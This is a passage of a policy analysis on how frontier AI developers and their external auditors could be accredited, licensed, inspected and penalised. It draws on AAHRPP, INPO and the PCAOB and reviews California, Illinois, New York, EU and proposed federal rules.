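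The visit usually lasts two to four days and can take place remotely. The visitors interview key staff and read minutes, audits and study files. West Virginia University tells its staff that AAHRPP chooses whom to interview. AAHRPP also refuses to accredit an organisation it cannot evaluate thoroughly.

About 30 days later the organisation receives a draft report, and it has another 30 days to point out factual errors and describe any corrections. AAHRPP's Council on Accreditation, a group of experienced site visitors that meets at least four times a year, makes the decision. An applicant that meets all the standards gets full accreditation for three years. One with only minor problems that don't breach regulations can get "qualified" accreditation. The Council can also postpone its decision while the organisation makes improvements, or withhold accreditation.

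AAHRPP renews accreditation for five years at a time, and an organisation must apply at least 12 months before its review date. If it falls short but seems able to correct the problem, its status becomes "pending" and it stays on AAHRPP's public list. AAHRPP removes organisations on probation from the list. The Council can revoke accreditation at any time. Time spent pending or on probation counts towards the next five years, so delaying corrections does not postpone the next renewal.

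### An AAHRPP for AI developers

An accreditor of AI review programmes could follow the same steps with different evidence. The developer would first compare its practice with common requirements, such as the earlier sample rules on triggers, quorum and records. The visitors would use server logs to choose which releases to trace. They would interview reviewers who had voted against a release, and try to deploy an unapproved model in a test copy of the release system.

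AAHRPP's visitors must be able to interview all key staff, which would be a large change for AI developers. A developer that insisted on a list of approved contacts, as OpenAI does with Apollo Research, could not be accredited under this approach.

Accreditation would need to move much faster. After a site visit, the two 30-day periods and the wait for the next quarterly meeting can add up to about five months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after it shelved GPT-6.1. The accreditor should therefore focus on features that change slowly, such as who appoints the board and whether its refusal binds the chief executive. Accreditation could last one year, and the developer would have to report any change to these features within days. The accreditor could then decide whether to visit again.

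AAHRPP's standards also build on federal regulations that make a review board's refusal binding, but no American law gives an AI developer's board that power. An AI accreditor would have to decide whether an advisory board could qualify. If it accredited advisory boards, OpenAI could win accreditation without changing who decides on releases, and many people would assume that its board could stop one. Developers could decline to apply if the accreditor instead required boards to have that power.

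Accreditation would also be harder because there are so few AI developers. AAHRPP has enough research institutions to draw on that it can find visitors with no stake in the one they inspect, and can withdraw an institution's accreditation without endangering its own survival. An AI accreditor with six clients would lose a sixth of its income if one left in anger, and any reviewer from another developer would work for a direct competitor. The accreditor could instead hire evaluators, former regulators and people who have run medical review boards, since checking whether the refusals of a developer's board were binding doesn't require knowing how the company trains its models. A specialist would still have to judge whether the developer's board had understood the evidence.

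### Peer review by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It has 22 members, including every organisation licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States, according to the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The members fund INPO, and their chief executives make up most of its board. About 60 people on loan from the industry work alongside its 300 staff (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*).

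Teams from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which include employees of other operators, visit nuclear plants and compare them with INPO's standards, which often go further than the law. When a team finds a serious shortcoming, it writes an "area for improvement" that documents the shortcoming and its causes, and INPO later checks that the plant has corrected it. The plant's owner also receives an overall numerical grade. Between visits, plants all send INPO the same kinds of operating data, and INPO places each plant in one of four categories according to how much attention it needs. In January 2026, just under 70 per cent of plants were in the category needing the least attention. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Ho Nieh, who chairs the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything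 the NRC does".

Grades and reports stay confidential because INPO believes staff speak more frankly when nobody will use their words against the plant. Pressure to improve comes from other executives. If a utility ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive raises it with the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership. The other chief executives have reason to support this, since one accident could turn the public against all their plants.

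Poor results also raise insurance costs for many INPO members, because INPO gives its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer they belong to.

### Could rival AI developers inspect each other?

A team inspecting OpenAI might include the accreditor's own staff, a biological testing expert from Google DeepMind and a security engineer from Anthropic. They would read safety cases, watch the review board at work and grade the programme. The grades would go to the chief executives of all the participating companies and to their insurers. Inspectors who do the same job at another company would be hard to mislead, and using them would ease the shortage of qualified auditors.

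Trade secrets are the most obvious obstacle. INPO's members agree not to use its information for competitive advantage, but INPO is struggling to recruit a new generation of reactor companies that are competing to sell their own designs. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for suppliers. INPO is drawing up confidentiality agreements with some of the newcomers. AI developers have at least as much to protect, and visitors would take what they learned about training methods back to their own companies. Visitors could be limited to release records and safety cases, and could agree not to work on models for some months afterwards, but few companies would willingly lend their best people on those terms.

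Safety is also more profitable for a nuclear operator than for an AI developer. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so a plant that avoids shutdowns earns more. A developer that holds back a model loses revenue straight away and may lose customers to a rival. AI developers do share some risk to their reputations, since six companies signed the White House Accord together after the incidents of 2026. But a company that thinks it is ahead may care more about its lead than about the industry's reputation.

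Nuclear operators can also measure much of what they are trying to improve. They count emergency shutdowns, radiation doses and the share of its potential output each plant can produce, and INPO compares these figures across the industry. AI developers have no agreed measure of whether a model is safe. A 98 per cent refusal rate on one company's test may be worse than 90 per cent on a harder one. An AI equivalent of INPO could start with figures that any visitor can count, such as the share of releases with a complete approval record and the time taken to correct a nonconformity. These would help compare how carefully companies follow their procedures, but a company that follows them carefully could still have a dangerous model.

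The link to insurance would probably be weaker. Anthropic warned in the filing for its share sale that a catastrophic AI incident might be uninsurable, and an insurer that doesn't cover a catastrophe has little reason to charge more for the risk of one. Insurers could still use the grades to price smaller losses, such as damage from a model that breaks into another company's systems.

INPO works alongside the NRC, a regulator with legal powers. If INPO learns that a utility has broken federal rules, it must make sure the NRC finds out. The public cannot read INPO's reports, but it can rely on the NRC to inspect the same plants. If AI developers copied INPO's secrecy without an equivalent agency, outsiders would have to trust grades they couldn't see, given by companies with a shared interest in looking safe. Private review can also become a reason for less government inspection. Camacho reports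 that Nieh has cited the nuclear industry's strong safety culture to justify plans that include fewer inspections.

Devanney, a critic who blogs about nuclear power, argues that the large utilities control INPO and don't want new competitors. He adds that a plant's INPO dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium. His account is one-sided, but the concern also applies to AI, because the largest developers could write requirements that only they could afford to meet.

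Six AI developers that took turns inspecting each other would also be tempted to go easy, because the company each one graded this year might grade it next year. INPO's programme for accrediting nuclear plants' training courses has a better way to make decisions. According to Gallier, it draws on a pool of 16 to 24 people from the nuclear industry, universities and industrial training outside the nuclear field, plus NRC nominees. Five of them decide each case, and three of the five must come from outside the utilities. Accreditation lasts six years, and the NRC checks every year that the process meets its training rule.

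An AI accreditor could use employees of the developer's rivals as visitors because of their expertise, and leave the decision to a panel like this one. The panel could read the visitors' evidence as well as their grade, and send someone else to check a report that seemed too lenient.

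## Licensing and supervising the auditors

In most of the United States, anyone can offer to audit an AI developer. California is the first state to regulate who may do so, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, and it will not bar unregistered auditors until 2029. Other kinds of auditor already have their work checked. Accreditors accompany management-system certifiers on client visits, and a board created by Congress re-examines audits of listed companies.

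### What an accreditor inspects

Most countries have a national accreditation body, which recognises organisations that certify, test or inspect. Each EU country may have only one, and it must not make a profit. The United States has several private accreditors that compete for business, including the ANSI National Accreditation Board, which accredited Anthropic's certifier, Schellman. To guard against leniency, accreditors from different countries inspect each other, and those that pass accept each other's decisions.

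The rules come from international standards. ISO/IEC 17011 applies to accreditors and bars them from selling the services they accredit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of any management system, whether for quality, computer security or AI. For example, a certifier may not advise clients on building the system it will certify, and it must wait at least two years after doing a client's internal audits before certifying that client. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifying AI management systems, including what auditors must know about AI.

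Suppose a certifier applies for accreditation to certify AI developers. The accreditor would work roughly as follows:

1. Documents: It reads the certifier's procedures and its rules on conflicts of interest, and asks who owns the certifier and what else they sell.
2. Staff: It checks how the certifier decides that someone is competent to audit an AI company, then looks at the records of particular auditors.
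3. Client files: At the certifier's office, assessors pick several clients and follow each file from contract to certificate. They look for audits that were too short and certificates that the evidence does not support.
4. Witnessing: Assessors go with an audit team to a client and watch it work. They are judging the auditors, so they leave the questions to them.
5. Decision: The certifier corrects any nonconformities, and people who took no part in the assessment decide whether to accredit it.

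A certifier's accreditation lasts at most five years, and the accreditor visits at least every two years. Accreditation covers only the standards listed in it, so a certifier accredited for computer security must apply again to certify against an AI standard.

Witnessing an audit probably reveals the most about an auditor, because one who accepts vague answers can still produce a tidy file. It is also the hardest step to transfer to frontier AI. An observer at an audit of OpenAI's or Anthropic's review board would hear the same secrets as the auditor, and the developer would have to agree to admit another outsider. Agreements with auditors should therefore provide for an observer from the start.

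The international accreditation system also does not quite fit the work. Schellman certified Anthropic about six months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, so Schellman's accreditor had no published international standard on what an auditor of AI management systems should know. That standard covers only certification. Checking whether a safety case is true is closer to the work covered by ISO/IEC 17029, a general standard for bodies that verify claims, which contains nothing specific to AI. Someone would have to write AI-specific requirements before an accreditor could recognise a reviewer like METR for the work it does.

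### California's compulsory register

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a register that auditors must join, and SB 813 creates a higher status that they may apply for. Neither law requires developers to commission audits. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July, does require annual independent audits for major frontier developers, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026).

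*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) applies to a "covered AI audit", which examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows its published safety framework would probably count, because California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to follow theirs, but a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons probably would not. An evaluator could therefore do some of the most important safety work in California without registering.

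To register, an auditor gives its contact details, a description of its services in up to 500 words, any accreditations it holds, and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor uses and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, though the auditor may redact trade secrets. It then has to follow rules on conflicts of interest, reports and records:

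- It may not audit a company if a financial, business, employment or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count as such a tie.
- It may not audit controls that it designed or ran itself.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
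- Its report must give the scope, the results and the evidence for them, suggest corrections where appropriate, and say whether the company followed its own safety protocols. It must also describe what the auditor could not examine.
- It must keep the report and supporting documents for at least ten years.

The requirement to describe gaps is especially useful, since it covers any important system or evidence the developer withheld. But the auditor only has to give the report to the developer, and the law does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

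Earlier drafts of the law would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final text forbids individuals to seek, negotiate or accept such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so someone could sign a favourable report and ask the developer for a job a few days later.

Registration is also weak evidence of competence. The law requires each audit team to collectively have the necessary knowledge and skills, but it does not require the state to test this before listing an auditor. The Government Operations Agency, which will run the register, may investigate when someone reports misconduct. It can remove an auditor after giving notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem, and can refer the case to the attorney general. The statute does not provide for routine inspections. Complaints will probably expose an auditor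 who cheats a client, but a lenient auditor and a developer that wants leniency have no reason to report each other. The law helps by protecting the auditor's employees if they report misconduct, and the agency could add inspections by regulation.

### Independent verification organisations

*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) defines an independent verification organisation (IVO) as an AI auditor that a state agency has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. An applicant must submit its qualifications, the metrics and methods it proposes to use, and any documents the agency needs to check them.

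The agency will write the detailed criteria. At a minimum, it must consider how an applicant assesses risks, whether it has enough technical experts, how it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is free from control by the company it assesses. An IVO may charge that company market rates, but its payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's status, and these must consider false statements, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence.

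Each year an IVO must report its standards and methods to the agency and the legislature, along with any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years. The reports summarise the IVO's methods and don't have to include audit results, so a legislator could learn from one that an IVO interviews staff, but not how well it conducted the interviews.

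Two provisions could weaken the criteria. The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts, so developers will help write the rules for their own auditors. The developers' knowledge is hard to replace, but the agency should publish what each group asked for. The agency must also accept existing audits that meet its requirements, where practicable. The law firm writing on Mondaq thinks this could save money for companies already audited under standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. An IVO could reasonably rely on a certificate instead of checking the same training records again, but it should still examine release decisions.

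The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary and flexible framework. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), the bill's sponsor was Fathom, the nonprofit that favours a competitive market in verification, and the January text would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. The final law instead gives the work to an existing agency. Although the framework is voluntary, a developer may want an IVO's audit, partly because a court can consider it in a lawsuit over harm.

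### The new timetable

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the agency to work faster. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought two deadlines forward but could not change when the ban on unregistered auditors begins.

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline under the order |
|---|---|---|
| The agency publishes the criteria and application procedure for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
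| The agency opens the register and begins listing auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Unregistered auditors may no longer offer or conduct covered audits | 1 January 2029 | No change |

For 13 months, then, auditors will be able to register but will not have to. The companies that signed the White House Accord are to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026, four months before California publishes its criteria, so none of those auditors can be an IVO when hired. A developer's contract could require the auditor to apply for IVO status once applications open, and the developer to publish the outcome.

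### The recommendations of 18 November

The order also asked for advice on stronger laws. The state published this advice on 18 November, after consulting the experts Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. The testing requirement would make California's voluntary audits compulsory.

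CalMatters reported three recommendations about the auditors. The state would license IVOs and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or technical expertise. It would consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that AI companies no longer hired their own. It would add a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay auditors and spend the money on CalCompute, a planned public cloud computing service.

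Most of these proposals would need new legislation. California's legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly, but the parts of his statement that CalMatters quoted were about incident reporting and the power to shut models down, and did not mention auditors.

A revocable licence would be stronger than IVO status if developers had to use a licensed auditor. At present, an auditor that loses its IVO status loses a distinction but can presumably keep auditing while it stays on the register. Under the proposal, an auditor that lost its licence could no longer do this work. The state would also need lesser penalties, such as a fine or a ban on new clients, because officials might hesitate to revoke a licence if only three auditors had one.

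State assignment of auditors addresses a pressure that evaluators themselves describe. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that assignment can help when combined with proper pay and re-checks. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in the same week the recommendations came out, so if a state official then picked OpenAI's auditor, the company could claim that the state had chosen someone to find evidence for its lawsuit. Drawing the auditor at random from the licensed list would mostly answer this objection.

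The surcharge is the weakest of the three ideas because a developer could pay less of it by buying a shallower audit. At an illustrative rate of 10 per cent, a $1 million audit would raise $100,000 and a $300,000 audit would raise $30,000. A levy based on the developer's size or spending would not create this incentive.

CalCompute could help auditors if they were among its users. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for their models, on credits that OpenAI paid for. Few nonprofits could easily afford that for a single inquiry. Public computing would let auditors run openly available models to read records, but they would still need a developer's permission to use its private models.

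### How the United States inspects its financial auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is an example of routine supervision. Congress created it in 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, to supervise the firms that audit listed companies. Until then, the profession had largely policed itself. The PCAOB is a private nonprofit, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, appoints its members and approves its budget and standards. It is funded mainly by fees on listed companies and brokers, so it does not depend on the auditors it inspects for money.

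The PCAOB registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and punishes violations. Each year it inspects every firm that audits more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects the others at least every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's completed audits, concentrate on the riskiest parts, read the working papers and question the auditors. They look for opinions that the auditor signed without enough evidence.

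In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 39 per cent of the audits it reviewed, down from 46 per cent the year before. For the Big Four firms in the United States, the rate fell from 26 per cent to 20 per cent.

A deficiency means that the auditor did not do enough to know whether the accounts were correct. They may have been, so the 39 per cent figure is not the share of companies that published false accounts. The rate also overstates how common deficient audits are, because the PCAOB deliberately picks many of the riskier ones. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 audits are risky, and that 40 per cent of the risky audits and 10 per cent of the others are deficient. The true rate is 16 per cent, but inspectors who chose 90 risky audits and 10 ordinary ones would expect to find 37 deficient audits out of 100. A falling rate may mean that auditors improved or that inspectors chose a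 different mix of audits.

The figures show that qualified people at licensed firms, working to detailed standards, often sign opinions they have not adequately supported. There is no reason to expect AI auditors to do better with newer standards and less experience.

Better evidence that inspection improves audits comes from foreign auditors. Foreign firms audit many companies listed in the United States, and some governments prevented the PCAOB from inspecting those firms. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux reported in 2016 that auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely than those it could not to warn that a client might fail, and that they reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. The two groups worked in different countries, so inspection may not explain the whole difference. When China gave the PCAOB full access in 2022, PCAOB inspectors reviewed eight audits by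 two firms in mainland China and Hong Kong and found deficiencies in seven.

Inspectors can be compromised as well. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and, with their help, obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG staff then improved some of those files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating by employees in training exams. A regulator can also lose political support. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the provision did not survive in the Senate.

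### A PCAOB for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" on this model. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, it could inspect every audit every year, so there would be no list of chosen audits to leak. Inspectors should still keep secret which findings they plan to re-examine. They could reread a sample of release decisions, listen to recorded interviews, and ask why the auditor accepted a manager's explanation without checking it.

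With so few audits, an overall deficiency rate would be almost useless. If two of six audits were deficient, the rate would be 33 per cent, but if those six were a random sample of the auditors' work, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 78 per cent. The supervisor should instead publish what went wrong in each audit.

An AI supervisor should disclose more than the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, does. The PCAOB's public reports do not name the companies whose audits were deficient, and its criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay secret by law if the firm corrects the problems within 12 months. If there were only six AI developers to audit, readers could easily guess which one a report described. The supervisor might as well name the developer and auditor, and withhold only details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret. A grace period for correcting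 weaknesses in quality controls is still sensible, but if an auditor reached an unsupported conclusion about a model already in use, the supervisor should disclose that at once.

A supervisor would have to recruit inspectors who understand the work well enough to challenge it. The PCAOB sets its own pay outside the civil service scales, and that freedom would matter even more in AI. The supervisor could also borrow specialists for narrow questions, as long as its own staff ran the inspections and wrote the reports.

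### Who would qualify for a licence?

AI companies employ many of the people who could do this work. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says frontier companies "hold much of the relevant technical expertise". According to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026), nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. That figure overstates the problem a little because it includes many firms that do not build frontier models, but developers do attract many of these experts. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (2026) notes that American professors of philosophy, political science and economics have median salaries of $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Hashim thinks access to the systems may tempt outside experts even more than the money.

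Legislators and industry disagreed about whether to build a supply of auditors before requiring audits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier draft of AB 1405 described the bill's register of auditors as a way to identify reliable ones "should such auditing be required by law in the future". BSA, a trade association for software companies, objected to SB 813, arguing that policymakers should first decide where independent verification is necessary. It warned that early criteria could entrench immature methods, and that people might think a state-designated independent verification organisation was necessary even where other checks would work better.

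BSA is right that a state label can make a weak method look established. But Illinois already requires audits and the Accord's signatories have promised them, so the main effect of waiting would be that developers hire auditors without public criteria. The agency can reduce the risk by describing what an auditor must be able to find and letting applicants show that their methods can find it.

BSA also argues that the credibility of verification depends on the quality of the auditors, which is a good argument for strict entry rules. But such rules can easily measure the wrong thing. If a licence required 100 qualified auditors, five years of formal audit experience and insurance for $50 million of losses, the Big Four accounting firms could probably meet all three conditions within months. METR, which has six people inside Anthropic, might meet none of them, although it found faults in Anthropic's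 survey that a firm without AI researchers would probably have missed.

AB 1405 already treats accountants differently from other auditors. A licensed accountant or accounting firm satisfies the law's rules on independence and competence by following the accountancy profession's own standards, and can satisfy the rules on reports in a similar way. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the state's Board of Accountancy, which investigates. Accounting firms therefore don't have to follow two sets of rules, and their profession's standards on independence are detailed and long established. But those standards require competence only in general terms, and the Board has no obvious expertise in frontier AI. Nonprofit evaluators also have to learn new rules under a new supervisor, which their largest competitors, the accounting firms, do not.

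In the PCAOB's figures, the Big Four had a much lower deficiency rate than auditors as a whole, which is some support for favouring large firms. But the Big Four have done financial audits for generations, and nobody has yet compared their work on AI safety with that of the specialists.

Evaluators have proposed standards that small organisations could meet. A nonprofit with ten employees can satisfy the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions on ownership, other business and pay as easily as a firm with 10,000. These conditions also fit California's laws well, since the conditions and the laws both allow ordinary fees, and the agency has to consider standards that AI auditors have published. The agency could reasonably start from the Forum's conditions and add a rule that was dropped from AB 1405, a one-year wait before taking a job with the audited company. It should be more cautious about letting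 evaluators define competence, because established organisations could define it as whatever they already do.

Licensing by task would exclude fewer good people. One licence could cover checking release records and interviewing staff, another biological testing, and a third computer security. An accounting firm might hold the first and SecureBio the second. A full audit of a developer would need a team that held all the licences relevant to the developer's models. California's wording allows this, because an IVO can employ technical experts or engage them from outside. One licensed organisation should still sign the report and take responsibility for all of it.

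New organisations can gain experience of auditing frontier developers only by auditing one, so the agency could also give them a provisional licence for a single task and send an observer to their first audit. Before licensing any applicant, the agency could ask it to examine the same fictional developer as every other applicant, with two deliberate faults to find: a release missing from the board's register and a safety test run on the wrong version of the model. An applicant that found neither would not get a licence, however many auditors it employed.

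## Deciding what follows when a developer fails or refuses

A licensed auditor may find that a developer skipped a safety test, and the developer may do nothing about it. The developer may also refuse to show the auditor its records. In either case, the consequences depend on who else learns of the problem and what power they have over the company.

### Seven consequences, from mild to severe

| Consequence | Who decides | How the developer can contest it |
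|---|---|---|
| Private correction | Management, after the auditor reports a nonconformity | It disputes the finding in writing, and the directors settle the matter |
| Public finding | The auditor, where a law or contract requires publication | It corrects factual errors in the draft and redacts secrets |
| Loss of a certificate | The certifier | It appeals to the certifier, then complains to the accreditor |
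| Dearer insurance or lost contracts | Insurers and customers | It offers better evidence or goes elsewhere |
| Greater liability | A court, after someone sues over harm | It defends the case and can appeal |
| Fine | A court or regulator | It answers the allegations, then appeals |
| Bar on release | A government | It asks for a hearing, then goes to court |

Milder consequences are usually faster because they need less proof. A company can run a missed test within days of hearing from an auditor, while a lawsuit over the same test could last for years. It makes sense to start with a private correction and a deadline, and to impose harsher consequences if the company misses the deadline. However, a dangerous model that customers are already using may have to come off the market at once.

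Insurers and customers can act without any new law. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for $500 million of damage from a model that breaks into other companies' systems, and puts the chance of a total loss at 1 per cent a year. The cover costs $5 million a year before the insurer's expenses and profit. If an audit shows that staff skip safeguard tests, and the insurer doubles its estimate, the price rises to $10 million. But the insurer has to know about the finding, so the policy should require the developer to hand over its audit reports, much as the nuclear operators' insurer receives inspection reports.

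A public agency could likewise buy only from developers with a recent audit and no overdue corrections. This is risky because governments also choose suppliers for other reasons. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) cites a report that the Pentagon was still blacklisting Anthropic in May 2026, after relations between the two broke down. A purchasing rule should therefore specify in advance which audit findings disqualify a supplier.

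### What the present rules allow

The White House Accord, being voluntary, reaches only the first step, private correction.

From 1 January 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the act with Californian and EU rules that generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. The state might never learn about a skipped test unless it caused an incident or an employee reported it.

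Illinois also requires an audit, which New York does not, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to hire an outside auditor every year if they have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

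The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework and the law's disclosure rules. The framework must describe how the company reviews test results and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company, so the audit can cover the review board's work. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the company has given real power to the senior staff responsible for them. But the framework only has to deal with catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The law also doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the company's thresholds are sensible.

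Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Only the attorney general can sue over a violation, and the maximum fines match New York's.

These fines may be too small to deter a company from refusing an audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit deep enough to check release decisions costs $1 million or more, so the first fine could cost less than the audit. It is less clear whether a company could be fined for hiring an auditor but withholding records. The law requires access to all reasonably necessary material, but does not list refusing access among the violations that carry a fine. The attorney general could argue that an auditor without the records had not really performed the audit.

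Illinois's rules could still have effects well beyond the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will operate their models in those states and across the country.

The European Commission has the strongest powers now in force. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, examine the models itself or through independent experts, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or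 increase the fine.

For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, a $1 million fine equals about ten minutes of revenue, while a fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue is $1.5 billion. The Commission may never impose the maximum, but the company's lawyers would have to take the possibility seriously.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would let the US government suspend a dangerous model. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it still in committee in September. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte.

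One of the main changes concerns state laws. The original text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting, which could block Illinois's audits before the first one takes place. States could still set rules for the AI they buy, including requiring audits of their suppliers. An outline that Trahan released on 19 November would keep state laws stricter than the federal one, but she had not published a new text by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

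Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January must start again in the next. Democrats will then control both houses, but a Republican president can veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan interest in several kinds of AI law, but considers their scope and timing uncertain. In February the White House opposed a Republican's AI safety bill in Utah, calling it "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

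The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), divides developers by size. Those with more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years would need an annual compliance audit, much like Illinois's. Those with more than $5 billion of revenue and more than $10 billion of such spending would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. Safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The verifier would report at least every six months.

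### One missed test under two regimes

Suppose a very large developer's framework requires that, before every release, staff test the filter that blocks help with biological weapons. On 1 March the testers are busy, and the review board approves a new model without the test. Customers get the model the same day. An auditor finds the missed test and delivers a report on 1 September. The table shows what would follow under Illinois's law once the audits begin, and under the original FRONTIER Act if Congress had passed it.

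| Date | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | The developer receives the report | The developer and the Commerce Department receive it at the same time |
| By 15 September | No deadline | The developer tells the verifier how it will correct the problem |
| By 22 September | No deadline | The verifier gives a signed opinion on whether the correction is enough |
| By 1 October | The developer publishes a redacted report and sends it to the state | The developer publishes a redacted report and sends the department the verifier's opinion |

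In Illinois, the auditor must describe the missed test and make any recommendations for preventing a repeat. The law sets no deadline for correcting the problem, and the model can stay on sale. The attorney general could sue the company for breaking its own framework. A public claim to have followed the framework could be a second violation, unless the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

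Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would have to explain its plan, and the department could order another assessment to check that the company carried it out. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting the verifier's recommendations, although regulations under it could make some corrections compulsory. It allows fines of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. If a court found that the company had broken its framework every day from 1 March to 1 September, the maximum fine would be $184 million. In Illinois the maximum would be $1 million for a first violation. Refusing to give the verifier access would also carry a daily fine.

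Neither regime would automatically take the model off the market. This is reasonable, because a missing test does not prove that the filter fails. Somebody should run the test immediately. If the filter works, the failure was procedural. If the filter fails so badly that the verifier sees an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend the model, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. The first order would last at most 45 days. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and rule. This is a weak appeal because the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, would be reviewing the Secretary's own order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding.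 The company could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but the model would stay suspended unless the court decided otherwise.

Defying an order could cost the $50 billion company $10 million a day, or about 7 per cent of its daily revenue. Executives would probably worry more about prison, since wilful violations carry a sentence of up to ten years.

### When an audit helps a company in court

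Under California's SB 813, if someone sues a company over harm from an AI model, an audit of the model under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq calls the phrase's exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

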